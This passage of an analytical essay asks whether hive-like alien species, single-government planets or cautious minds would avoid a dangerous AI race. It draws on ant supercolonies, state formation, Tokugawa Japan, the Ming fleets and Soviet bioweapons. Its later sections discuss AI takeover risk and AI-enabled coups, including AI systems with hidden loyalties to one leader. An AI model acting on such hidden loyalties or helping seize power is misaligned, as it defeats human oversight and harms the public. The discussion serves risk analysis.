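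Workers from the same supercolony never attacked each other, even when their nests were thousands of kilometers apart. Ants tap strangers with their antennae longer or more often than nestmates, but pairs from distant nests tapped each other about as often as pairs from the same nest (9.1 and 9.4 times in ten minutes). Of the 241 trials that paired workers from the two supercolonies, 235 ended in a death.

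Giraud and colleagues then kept the colonies in the laboratory under identical conditions and repeated the tests after six and 18 months. Argentine ant workers live for less than a year, so every ant in the last round had hatched in captivity and had never met an enemy. Ants from enemy colonies still killed each other every time. Their hostility evidently comes from inherited chemical labels rather than from diet, surroundings or experience.

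Ants might fight more in a vial than outdoors, where a worker can run away, so Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, studied the borders between supercolonies. They found 16 places in southern California where two supercolonies met along a sharp line, and visited nine of them every week for six months. The fighting was intense and did not die down. Thomas collected dead workers along short stretches of border and used them to estimate the deaths around one of the smaller supercolonies, at Lake Hodges north of San Diego. According to *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006), a university account of the research, at least 15 million workers died there in the six months, which is more than 80,000 a day.

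More recent tests in Japan gave the same result with groups of ants. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports trials of five ants against five. Ants from different parts of the city of Nara showed no hostility toward each other, but they were extremely hostile toward ants from three other supercolonies, in 522 trials against each supercolony.

Size makes such wars easier to sustain. A colony's population grows with the area of its territory, while the border it must defend grows more slowly. A round territory ten times as wide has a hundred times the area but only ten times the border, so it can put ten times as many workers on each meter of the front. The blog post *Supercolonies* (2010) makes this point about the Argentine ant, whose largest societies have a huge surplus of workers available for attack. Losing a worker also does the colony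 little harm, because she is sterile and would have died within months anyway.

In the 1970s the biologist Bert Hölldobler described honeypot ants in the deserts of the American Southwest that settle many territorial disputes by display instead of fighting to the death. Hundreds of workers from two colonies walk on stilted legs and posture at each other, and few of them are hurt. But if one colony is much stronger, it may raid the weaker one, kill its queen and carry off its young. Colonies can therefore keep a truce while they are evenly matched, but an intelligent hive species on the verge of building powerful AI would have to worry about what happens when one colony becomes much stronger than the others.

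### How a supercolony forms

One colony could come to cover a continent if many separate colonies stopped fighting and merged, or if one colony grew and crowded out the rest. A hive species that tended to merge would be much more likely to reach the age of AI in peace.

Giraud and colleagues favored an explanation close to a merger. An introduced ant has left most of its parasites and competitors behind, so its nests become crowded and neighbors meet constantly. Fighting them would then weaken a colony. In earlier experiments, colonies that tolerated their neighbors produced more workers than colonies that did not. Suppose that 70% of colonies carry one chemical label, 30% carry another, and each colony has four neighbors. On average, a colony with the common label has 1.2 hostile neighbors, and one with the rare label has 2.8. The rare colonies lose more workers and raise fewer young, so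 their label becomes rarer and eventually disappears. Giraud and colleagues called this genetic cleansing.

Giraud and colleagues proposed that selection had removed the variety in the European ants' labels. These ants had lost only 28% of the genetic variety found in a South American population, so at least six to 13 mated queens must have arrived. Chance could have removed the variety in labels if there had been only one or two founders, but Giraud and colleagues thought this unlikely with at least six.

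Later fieldwork made a merger less likely. Thomas and colleagues found that the supercolonies in California hardly interbreed and that the genetic gap between them is especially sharp at their borders, where fusion would be expected to show if proximity wore down hostility. They concluded that their results did not fit the idea of colonies fusing. The rival supercolonies probably descend from separate arrivals, perhaps in the soil of garden plants. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, found that the ant also forms supercolonies in its native range, but much smaller ones, between 25 and 500 meters across. This evidence suggests that the giant supercolonies abroad are ordinary colonies that met no serious rivals, rather than alliances of former enemies.

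The same colony can occupy several continents. The dominant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California probably come from one original introduction, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, and their workers do not attack each other. Human ships and trucks carried the ants. A hive species with its own ships could spread this way on purpose, so the colony that invented ocean travel might come to occupy most of the planet.

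On an ant-like world, unity would therefore come through conquest. Larger colonies can put more workers on each meter of border, so they should tend to win, and the number of rivals should fall with time, though not necessarily to one. The Lake Hodges colony still survived beside a neighbor that stretched for about 1,000 kilometers, and fighting continued at every border in the study.

### Why the largest colonies may not last

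Supercolonies are hard to explain under Hamilton's rule, which predicts that helping cannot spread when relatedness is zero. A worker in a supercolony spends her life raising whatever larvae are in the nest, and her relatedness to them is effectively zero. Giraud and colleagues reasoned that any mutation that made larvae grow into queens instead of workers should do well, because its carriers would breed while other ants fed their young. As the mutation spread, the supply of workers would shrink, so the supercolony might be "a transient social system doomed to failure".

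Pedersen and colleagues explained why small supercolonies can last despite this. In South America, a colony weakens when selfish mutants become common, a neighbor takes its land, and the mutants disappear along with the colony. A supercolony that covers a coastline has few neighbors that could take its land, and one that covered a planet would have none. Selection between groups cannot unite a planet, because planets do not compete (see the previous section). The ants point to a less obvious difficulty, which is that a colony that did unite its planet would no longer face the competition that had limited selfishness among its members.

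In a 2009 review, the biologist Heikki Helanterä and colleagues found that ant species with giant supercolonies are scattered across the ant family tree, without large groups of related species that share the habit. If such societies lasted for millions of years, they should have produced whole branches of descendants, so the pattern suggests an evolutionary dead end. The researchers also argued that the paradox is weaker than it seems, because a supercolony does have a boundary on a large enough scale, and the ants inside it are related to each other when compared with the ants outside. Workers may be following rules that evolved in small family nests.

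Cooperation that is brief on an evolutionary timescale can still last a very long time by historical standards. Argentine ants have avoided fighting within their supercolonies for about a century, or several hundred worker lifetimes. A decline over 10,000 years would look sudden on an evolutionary tree, but humans went from the first farms to computers in about that time. A hive species could therefore unite its planet and build AI before its cooperation began to break down.

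Whether a planet-wide colony would still be united when AI arrived depends partly on when it formed. If it united the planet long before anyone could build computers, it would have had time to decay into rival lineages. If it did so later, using ships and radios, it would have a good chance of still being whole, but it would have fought its wars of conquest with fairly advanced weapons. An intelligent colony might also avoid the decay altogether. Ants can't tell which larvae carry selfish mutations, but a species with genetic tests could detect and police them.

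### Generosity and war together

Among humans, too, altruism within a group may have depended on conflict with other groups. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles explored this with simulations in a 2007 paper, *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Each simulated person inherits two traits, which make them altruistic or not and parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their own group even though it leaves them worse off. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, while tolerant people gain from dealing with them peacefully.

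Altruism alone puts a person at a disadvantage, because an altruist makes sacrifices that a selfish neighbor avoids. Hostility to outsiders alone does too, because a hostile person misses the gains from trade. But people with both traits will fight for their group, and groups with many such fighters win wars and take the losers' land. Choi and Bowles found that under conditions likely for humans of the late Ice Age, the two traits could spread together, though neither could spread alone. Their simulated populations tended to end up with either many generous warriors and frequent war, or tolerant, selfish people and little war.

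People who are generous to their own group and tolerant of outsiders would help most in an AI race, but they did not last in the model. These tolerant altruists lose out by helping others and win no wars to make up for the loss. The simulation relies on assumptions about how often ancient groups fought, which archaeologists dispute, so it can show little more than that the explanation is possible.

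Kinship and policing would make members of a hive species generous without war, and in principle its colonies could be as tolerant as trading cities. But a colony would lose little when its soldiers died, because they would be workers who leave no offspring and may have no vote, whereas a human state sends people to war whose parents and children object. Colonies would therefore have weaker reasons than human states to avoid a fight, and at least as much to lose if a rival won. If this guess is right, enmity between hostile colonies would be close to 1 in the 2013 race model.

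### Do unified groups think better?

A hive might also be safer if its members think together better than humans do, because it might then notice dangers in a system that a quarreling species would miss. One experiment has directly compared how well hive animals and humans think together.

A team led by Tabea Dreyer and the physicist Ofer Feinerman at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science gave ants and human volunteers the same puzzle. Each group had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious move, pushing the long end into the first slit, doesn't work. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes how the load and maze came in different sizes to suit a single ant, seven ants, 80 ants, one person, six to nine people and 26 people. The ants, longhorn crazy ants about three millimeters long, tried to carry the load home because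 they mistook it for food.

Ants have no speech, so some groups of people had to work without talking or gesturing. They wore surgical masks and sunglasses and could communicate only by pulling on the handles, much as ants do by tugging at a load.

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) found that ants did better in larger groups and people did not. Hardly any single ant solved the puzzle, but groups of seven solved it about half the time, and groups of 80 always did if they had enough tries. People working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for silent groups and 75% for groups that could talk. These rates come from a blogger's reading of the paper, Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*.

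The ants improved even though no ant understood the puzzle. A newcomer pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds, then follows the load's current direction. In a large group no single ant can change that direction, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. A small group moves the load about at random. The large group's steady motion works as a short-term memory that no single ant holds.

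People in groups that could not talk chose the move they thought others would choose, which was usually the obvious and wrong one. Talking helped, but Feinerman's laboratory reports in the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* that groups that could talk still did only about as well as their average member and worse than their best.

This doesn't mean a colony is cleverer than a person. Humans beat ants on average, and only the best groups of ants did better than the worst groups of people. In Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants*, Feinerman said that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. The task also suits ants, which carry loads home every day, while the people had no time to go away and think, and no paper to draw on.

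The finding about momentum matters most for AI. A large group of ants searches a maze well because it keeps going in the direction it has already taken, but the same habit makes it bad at noticing a trap. A hive that had settled on a flawed method of controlling AI might follow it just as steadily. This is a guess from one experiment, but it fits the earlier worry that a species without rivals also lacks critics.

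### Whether colonies become intelligent at all

The discussion so far assumes that hives can become clever enough to build AI. Ants and termites have lived in colonies for more than 100 million years without coming close. It is hard to say whether something about hives makes this difficult or whether ants and termites happened to be limited by their small bodies.

A colony could in principle become intelligent as a whole, with its workers acting somewhat like brain cells, but it would need more than a large number of neurons. An ant's brain has roughly 250,000 neurons and a human's about 86 billion, so about 350,000 ants have as many neurons as one person. Leafcutter colonies can have several million ants, yet they cannot do what a child can. Ants communicate by touch and scent, which is far slower than signaling between neurons.

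Feinerman and Amos Korman reviewed what colonies can work out together in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017). They concluded that even the most complex group decisions known, such as how honeybees choose a new home, are simple compared with the neural circuits that let one ant keep track of the way back to its nest. They attributed this mostly to the workers' independence, since each worker, unlike a neuron, is a complete insect with its own senses and habits.

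A hive species with clever individuals seems more plausible. Naked mole-rats show that mammals can be eusocial, with a breeding queen and workers who help raise her young. No eusocial mammal has become unusually intelligent, though, and there is reason to expect that few would. Many biologists think that dealing with rivals, allies and liars did much to enlarge human brains, and a worker whose interests match her nestmates' has less use for those skills. But a large brain takes years to grow, and a colony full of nurses could raise slow-growing young better than two parents can. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

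Clever workers would also lose some of ants' ability to work together. Dreyer and colleagues concluded that simple minds cooperate easily in large numbers, while complex brains need a lot of communication to do so. Intelligent hive workers would have opinions and need to discuss them. They might still want the same outcome, which is what keeps a colony from racing against itself, but they would not act in unison.

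### One team, or a few disciplined rivals

Three kinds of hive world could have a single team. In the first, one colony has conquered the planet recently enough that it has not yet broken up. In the second, colonies have learned to police selfish lineages, which keeps a worldwide colony together. In the third, separate colonies cooperate through treaties and inspection, as humans might. Earth has only a partial example of the first kind, in which the winning colony still has enemies.

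Unless one colony covers the planet, a hive world has a few colonies, each far more disciplined than a human state. This discipline has one advantage, which is that no ambitious employee leaves to start a new company when a colony decides to stop its AI work. But it also makes secrets easier to keep. Human inspectors have often depended on defectors and whistleblowers, and a colony whose workers never betray it would have none. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a truce is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, so two hives might find it harder to trust each other than two human governments do.

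The 2013 race model gives a rough estimate of how often hives must unite to be safer on average than human-like species. Suppose that a share h of hive worlds has one team and the rest have three hostile colonies (e = 1). With μ = 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, three such colonies face a 67% chance of disaster and a lone team faces none, so the average for hive worlds is 0.67·(1 − h). Five human-like rivals with mild enmity (e = 0.25) face a 20% chance, so hive worlds are safer on average only if more than 70% of them are united. With stronger enmity (e = 0.5), the human-like rivals face a 60% chance, and hive worlds are safer if more than about 10% of them are united.

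Evidence from ants suggests that h is well below 70%, because the most successful colonies on Earth still have hostile neighbors after a century of expansion. Whether h is above 10% depends mostly on how quickly the first colony to cross the oceans can eliminate the others. Ants provide no evidence about this, because they crossed the oceans on human ships.

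## Would a planet under one government hold back?

A species without ant-like colonies could still have a single team building AI if one government ruled its whole planet. How much this helps depends on how many planets have one government when their inhabitants become able to build powerful AI, and on whether such a government would be careful. Human history bears on both points, though every case involves only part of one planet.

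### Why some regions unite

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the American anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that the first states arose through war, because independent communities never give up their sovereignty unless something outside forces them to. But people have also fought wars in many places where no state appeared, and Carneiro thought states formed where the losers could not leave.

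In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move away and live about as well as before, because villages lay far apart and almost any patch of forest was good for farming. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in some 78 short, narrow valleys enclosed by mountains, sea and desert. Once fields filled a valley, a defeated village had nowhere to go, so it paid tribute to the victor and often lost its independence. The strongest chiefdom eventually took the whole valley, strong valleys conquered weak ones, and in the end the Incas ruled all of Peru.

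Carneiro called this process circumscription and admitted that he had inferred much of the Peruvian story. *Circumscription Theory* (Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, 2016) found that his later model of the first chiefdoms works without circumscription. *Early State Formation* argues that early states arose only where wild food was unusually plentiful, which would make circumscription irrelevant.

If Carneiro was right, conquest across a planet should work as it did in Peru's valleys. Once the good land is full, losers have nowhere to flee, and conquest should continue until one state is left. In 1978 Carneiro estimated that the number of independent communities and states had fallen from several hundred thousand around 1000 BC to fewer than 200, and projected a single world state by about 2300. Humans seem likely to build powerful AI long before then. The number of states has also stopped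 falling. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because European empires broke up.

Geography may determine how fast a region unites. The scientist Jared Diamond popularized the idea that mountains, forests and jagged coasts kept Europe divided while China's smoother land helped it unite. Critics replied that China is more mountainous, with mountains covering over 37% of modern China and little more than 10% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested Diamond's idea with a simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*.

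They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. In 1000 BC every hexagon is an independent state. In each five-year step, neighboring hexagons may come into conflict, more often where the land is fertile. If the two sides belong to different states, with total farm output Y1 and Y2, the first state wins with probability

Y1/(Y1 + Y2) × 1/(1 + d)

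where d measures how much rough ground, heat or cold hinders the armies. On easy ground d is 0 and somebody always wins. In very rugged land d is 2, and two wars in three end without a conquest. A state three times as productive as its neighbor therefore wins 75% of its wars on a plain and only 25% in such mountains. Hexagons on a border can also break away, more often if the ground is difficult and the state's border is long.

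Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times, up to the year 1500. To measure unity, they squared each state's share of a region's land and added up the squares, so a single state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. China passes 0.5 after about 1,500 years and ends close to 1, while Europe is still at about 0.2. They then removed parts of the model to find out what caused the difference.

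| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| None | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| Heat and cold no longer hinder armies | China unites first, Europe is less divided than before |
| No obstacles on land or at sea | China unites first, and an empire from Eastern Europe conquers the West a few centuries later |
| All land equally fertile | Almost the same as with no change |
| No obstacles, and all land equally fertile | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

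The location of the obstacles matters. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, around a large, fertile northern plain, and a state that controlled the plain could overwhelm the rest. Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar strength. The rulers in the simulation never form alliances, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect alliances would widen the gap between China and Europe. European states repeatedly allied against a would-be conqueror such as Napoleon, whereas weak Chinese states had little to gain by resisting the northern power.

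The model works best for the regions it was built to explain. It produced large states in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States, where none existed, until the researchers added local farming conditions and a later start. Even within Eurasia, only China united fully, although large states regularly arose in northern India and the Middle East.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimated that the Roman Empire ruled about four-fifths of Europe's population at its height, and that no later state ruled more than about a fifth. He argued that Rome had rare advantages that no later power could recover, including weak neighbors and control of the Mediterranean. The simulation's results fit this account. Neither better harvests around the Mediterranean nor a military advantage for Rome produces a Roman Empire on its own. Together they produce larger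 Mediterranean empires, but these seldom reach beyond the Alps. When the researchers started the simulation from the map of the year 250, a Roman Empire that collapsed never returned, while China reunited after every collapse.

Scheidel also credits Europe's division with making the Industrial Revolution possible, because no single ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere. If that is right, a planet that united early might take much longer to invent computers.

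### A planet with one continent

A planet whose only land is one compact continent looks like the best candidate for a single government. In a model that divides land into hexagons, even Europe united when the researchers removed all obstacles. But the basic model cannot show whether a planet-wide state would last. A hexagon's chance of breaking away is proportional to the difficulty of its ground, so none breaks away on easy ground. Only hexagons that touch another state can secede, so a state that covered the whole continent could never lose land.

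A single continent might also be hard to unite because of its size. An army marching 28 kilometers a day needs almost a year to cross 10,000 kilometers. The Mongols built the largest connected land empire in history, about a sixth of the Earth's land, but Genghis Khan's grandsons were at war with each other within about 35 years of his death. Climate models suggest that the interior of Pangaea, the supercontinent that broke up about 200 million years ago, was very dry. On such a world, most good farmland might lie in coastal regions separated by desert.

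Large empires often break up from the inside. Alexander the Great's generals divided his conquests, and the Han dynasty's warlords split China into three kingdoms. Charles V, who came closest to ruling Europe in the 16th century, found his lands so hard to manage that he divided them between his son and his brother. China is the most firmly united large region on Earth, yet between 221 BC and 1911 it had one government for only 1,142 of 2,132 years, or about 54% of the time.

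States may also weaken with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off, so some lasted for millennia. The data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. If a planet united long before it had computers, its government would have to survive that period of rising risk.

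Uniting late avoids that problem but leaves little time. Humans had railways and telegraphs for only about a century before they built electronic computers, and no power conquered the rest in that time, despite two world wars. A species that took a thousand years to get from the telegraph to the computer would have had many more chances to unite.

A late union could also come peacefully. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a world government that grows out of international institutions as national elites merge, though these institutions still have almost no power to use force. He also considers conquest after a burst of uneven growth. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world economic output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%, enough to dominate everyone else. But if AI caused the jump, the planet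 would unite because somebody had won the AI race, and that union would come too late for it to count as a single-polity world.

Fewer than half of technological species probably have one government when AI arrives. This is a guess based on a few regions of one planet, but the simulations and the history of the largest empires support it.

### Japan gives up most of its guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths quickly learned to copy them, and by the end of the century Japan's warring lords were using tens of thousands of them. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals and became shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1603. His family governed for more than 260 years, and during that time guns almost disappeared from warfare.

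In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented Japan's turn away from guns as a deliberate choice. The shogun's government concentrated gunsmiths in a few places, required buyers to get official permission, and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill a master swordsman. With nuclear weapons in mind, he offered Japan as proof that a society can turn back from a dangerous technology.

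Historians have criticized much of this account. The historian David Howell showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer, and that villagers in some areas had more guns than the local lord's army. The government and the lords also kept their own stocks of guns. Other critics pointed out that orders for new guns would have fallen anyway, because the country was at peace.

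The critics' version makes Japan's rulers look less wise, but it supports the idea that a planet under one government would hold back better than Perrin's does. If peace was enough to end the competition for better guns, a united planet might not need unusual foresight to stop improving its weapons. The lesson extends less easily to AI, which a ruler without enemies could still use to cure diseases, do most work and keep watch on the population.

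Japan's peace also took constant enforcement, because some 260 lords still had their own troops. The shogun made them spend alternate years in his capital and leave their families there as hostages, and they needed his permission to repair a castle. A world government that allowed its provinces this much independence would need similar controls on data centers.

Outsiders ended Japan's restraint. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry sailed into the bay near the capital with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years, lords from the southwest who had bought modern Western rifles overthrew the shogunate. A planet-wide state would face no such outside pressure unless aliens arrived, but we cannot tell from Japan's case how long restraint would last without it.

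### The Ming fleets

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent Admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, which reached as far as Arabia and East Africa with more than 20,000 men at a time. The court then ended the voyages. Private overseas trade was illegal for most of the dynasty, and shipbuilders gradually lost the skill to build ships as large as Zheng He's.

Diamond argued that because China was politically united, a single decision at the Ming court could stop long-distance voyages from the whole country. Christopher Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to the Spanish court after the king of Portugal had rejected it. An AI developer rejected by one government can likewise try another, unless the whole planet is under one government.

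But Ming officials gave up the voyages because the fleets were expensive, the palace eunuchs who ran them had enemies among the scholar-officials, and the Mongols threatened the northern border. Fear of the ships themselves was not a reason. The same government kept making cannons and handguns because it had enemies to fight. Smugglers also broke the ban on trade. By the middle of the 16th century, they and pirates were fighting the authorities along the coast, and in 1567 the court legalized part of the trade.

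The Ming case is therefore evidence that one government can stop a technology more easily than many can, but not that it will stop the right one. A court that can end a program by order can also restart it. Smuggling is also a serious weakness in a ban on AI, because one group that evaded the inspectors could be enough to cause a takeover.

### The Soviet Union's secret weapons

The Soviet Union is the strongest counterexample to the idea that central control brings caution. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterward its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked to turn diseases such as plague and smallpox into weapons. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people.

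In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people downwind died. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments began to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain.

Unlike a planet under one government, the Soviet Union had powerful foreign enemies. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, but many Soviet officials apparently did not believe it. Without an enemy, Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to make these weapons.

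Other parts of the story have nothing to do with foreign enemies. The people of Sverdlovsk could not question the official account because the same state ran the laboratory, the police and the newspapers. Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, was a power plant and not part of any arms race. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods into a reactor of this type could briefly raise its power, but had not corrected the fault. A planet-wide government with the same habits could suppress warnings even when it was in no hurry, and a scientist like Pasechnik would have no other country to tell.

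Three cases chosen for their fame are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often unified states restrain themselves. But the rulers' motives were similar in all three. They gave up technologies that they did not need or that strengthened people they distrusted, and they pursued technologies that strengthened themselves. Whether a world government would hold back on AI may depend more on whether its rulers feel threatened by AI than on how dangerous AI is to the species. If they expected AI to give them obedient soldiers, tireless officials and total surveillance, they might see it as an asset until they lost control of it.

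### Safety, tyranny and decay

A world government needs real power to prevent an AI takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton in the 2000s for a single decision-making body at the highest level of a world, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI or even a strong set of self-enforcing shared rules. A planet can have one government without having a singleton. If that government is as weak as a medieval king, a rich province or company could build powerful AI in defiance of it.

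Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the case for such power. It argues that some future invention might be so destructive and so easy to make that civilization would almost certainly end unless it could reliably stop any individual or small group from using it, and could also make states cooperate. Stopping individuals and small groups would take extremely thorough policing, and making states cooperate would take effective global governance.

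The essay *Singleton* considers the same tradeoff. Under one government, the risk of nuclear war would fade and workable rules for AI would become at least conceivable, but a stable tyranny backed by mass surveillance would itself be a permanent catastrophe. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not move to another country. The whole species would then be unable to leave, like the people in Carneiro's valley.

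In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. Past totalitarian states had to keep up with freer rivals and could not hide that people lived better elsewhere. A global one would have neither problem. As Assadi quotes him, Caplan thought such a regime could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even keep it in power, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only dangerous changes.

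A planet whose government followed Caplan's rule would be an awful place to live and very unlikely to build powerful AI. But Caplan also thought that totalitarian regimes are weakest when a leader dies. Stalin's and Mao's successors, for example, loosened the systems they inherited. AI might remove this weakness. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could restore them to an earlier state if their goals drifted, so a regime could use them to preserve its values indefinitely.

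An aging ruler has a reason to hurry even without a foreign rival. Suppose that safe AI would take 30 years to build, a careless project would take 10 and fail half the time, and the ruler expects to live for 15 more years. A ruler who cares only about living to see the project succeed will choose the careless one, because the safe one would take too long. Elected leaders with short terms could face a weaker version of the same temptation. It would also be weaker in a species with very long lives, or one whose rulers cared about their successors.

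The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that a world government would decay. *Will World Government Rot?* (Hanson, 2021) observes that biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep improving, while large software systems, legal codes, old firms and empires tend to grow rigid. A world government might belong to the second group. With no outside competitor, its officials could spend their energy on internal fights and on securing privileges. It would also be a single point of failure, so one bad decision could ruin everyone.

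Decay would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, because a rigid bureaucracy might take centuries to build what competing firms build in years. But a government that cannot improve its software may not use the extra time for good alignment research. The worst case would be a government too rigid to understand AI but still able to order its construction.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson has since considered a more alarming possibility, a world government that is good at reaching its goals but has bad ones. He thinks existing forms of government are far from this. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak governments may have helped human cultures stay healthy by leaving them to compete, so that harmful customs lost ground. A strong government could protect its mistakes from such competition. His argument concerns culture over many generations, but it applies equally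 to a mistaken theory of how to control AI.

### Coordination without a world government

A planet might get the benefits of one government without having one. Assadi asks whether humanity can avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his main example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won the fights over territory without anyone choosing that outcome for humanity as a whole.

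Assadi identifies three things that could stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among independent groups, and a defensive advantage so large that groups can safely ignore each other. If all three are missing, he sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. The probability of that future is therefore at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination if there is no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage if the other two are absent. Assadi gives no numbers, but estimates of 60%, 70% and 80% would imply a chance of at least about 34%.

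Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. An AI race is an easier problem in one respect, because the government would need to last only until its people had built AI they could control. But defense is less help, because a secure border doesn't protect a group if somebody else's AI takes over the planet.

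Independent groups sometimes coordinate well. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved one place along each day. They watched each other and needed no outside police. Assadi discusses two obstacles for larger rivals, which may not know each other's strength and cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. If two states agree that the first would win a war 60% of the time, they could split what they are disputing 60–40. But the second state has reason to fear that the first will use its larger share to demand more.

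Technology might help with both obstacles. States could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. Assadi illustrates the difficulty with a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly passed fakes. The winner did this with a subtle error in how the program counted data. Assadi also doubts the common view that advanced AIs will cooperate easily by showing each other their code, since AIs that resemble today's may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains.

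A species that solved these problems would behave as one team in the race models whether or not it had one government. Assadi admits that the line between one state and many is blurred. He isn't sure which the United States was in the 1780s, when its central government was too weak to compel its members.

### Races inside the state

A planet under one government would still have rivals, since ministries compete for budgets, companies for customers and heirs for the throne. During the Second World War, the Japanese army and navy each ran their own atomic bomb project, although they served the same emperor and had too few physicists and too little uranium for even one. In 2026 the leading American AI companies are all subject to a government that could order them to slow down. It has cited competition with China as a reason not to, so a planet without rival states might do better, but companies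 would still have profits to protect and money to lobby officials.

The 2013 race model applies to these groups as well as to states, and enmity (e) matters as much as the number of groups. If capability has a weight of 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five companies take every precaution as long as e is 0.2 or less. A government can lower e by taxing the winner heavily, sharing the profits or making sure that the losers keep their livelihoods. It can also inspect every company and close a reckless one, which no government can do to companies in another country. These powers may be the greatest advantage of a world under one government, even if it lets companies compete.

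Struggles over who rules are much more dangerous. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled so that none could challenge him. A prince in that position loses as much if a brother wins as if a disaster kills everyone, so e is 1. If two such princes each had a team building AI to win the throne, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster, the same as for two hostile colonies. A planet at peace for a thousand years could run this risk at every succession, and people outside the palace might not know about the race.

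Human AI policy researchers have begun to discuss a smaller version of this problem, because some of them want Western governments to merge the leading AI companies into one project. In late 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively opposed a merger. They were unsure whether it would reduce racing overall, since foreign rivals might respond, but they expected it to concentrate power dangerously. A planet under one government would have no foreign rivals, so the doubt about racing would mostly disappear, but the concern about concentrated power would remain.

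*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could make it easier to seize power. A person who wants to overthrow a government normally needs the help of soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. AI systems that could replace these people might be loyal to one leader, openly or through a hidden instruction. A small group might also have the best systems to itself. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems.

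These safeguards would matter even more in a world with one government, because no foreign country could shelter the opposition or help it return. Powerful AI would also raise the stakes of rivalries within the government. A minister who loses a quarrel with another ministry might lose only an office while people still do the work of government, but might lose everything once the winner no longer needs anyone else's consent. Rivals in a government that had been stable for centuries could therefore become much more hostile to each other just as its engineers were getting close to building such an AI.

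## Would slower or more cautious minds avoid a race?

A species could also differ from humans in how its individuals think. Its world might have as many states and companies as ours, but be run by individuals who think more slowly or worry more than humans do. These traits need not occur together, and they affect a race in different ways. Caution changes how much risk a rival will accept, while slowness changes how many years everything takes.

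### How caution evolves

Natural selection favors caution when risks turn out the same way for every member of a population. For example, animals might each choose once in life between two ways to breed. The safe way yields 1.2 offspring, while the risky way yields 2.0 or 0.6 with equal chance, an average of 1.3.

Suppose first that each animal's luck is separate, so that one gambler finds a good nesting site while its neighbor finds a bad one. In a large population, about half the gamblers do well in every generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of 1.3 each time. The number of cautious animals grows by a factor of only 1.2, so the gamblers eventually replace them.

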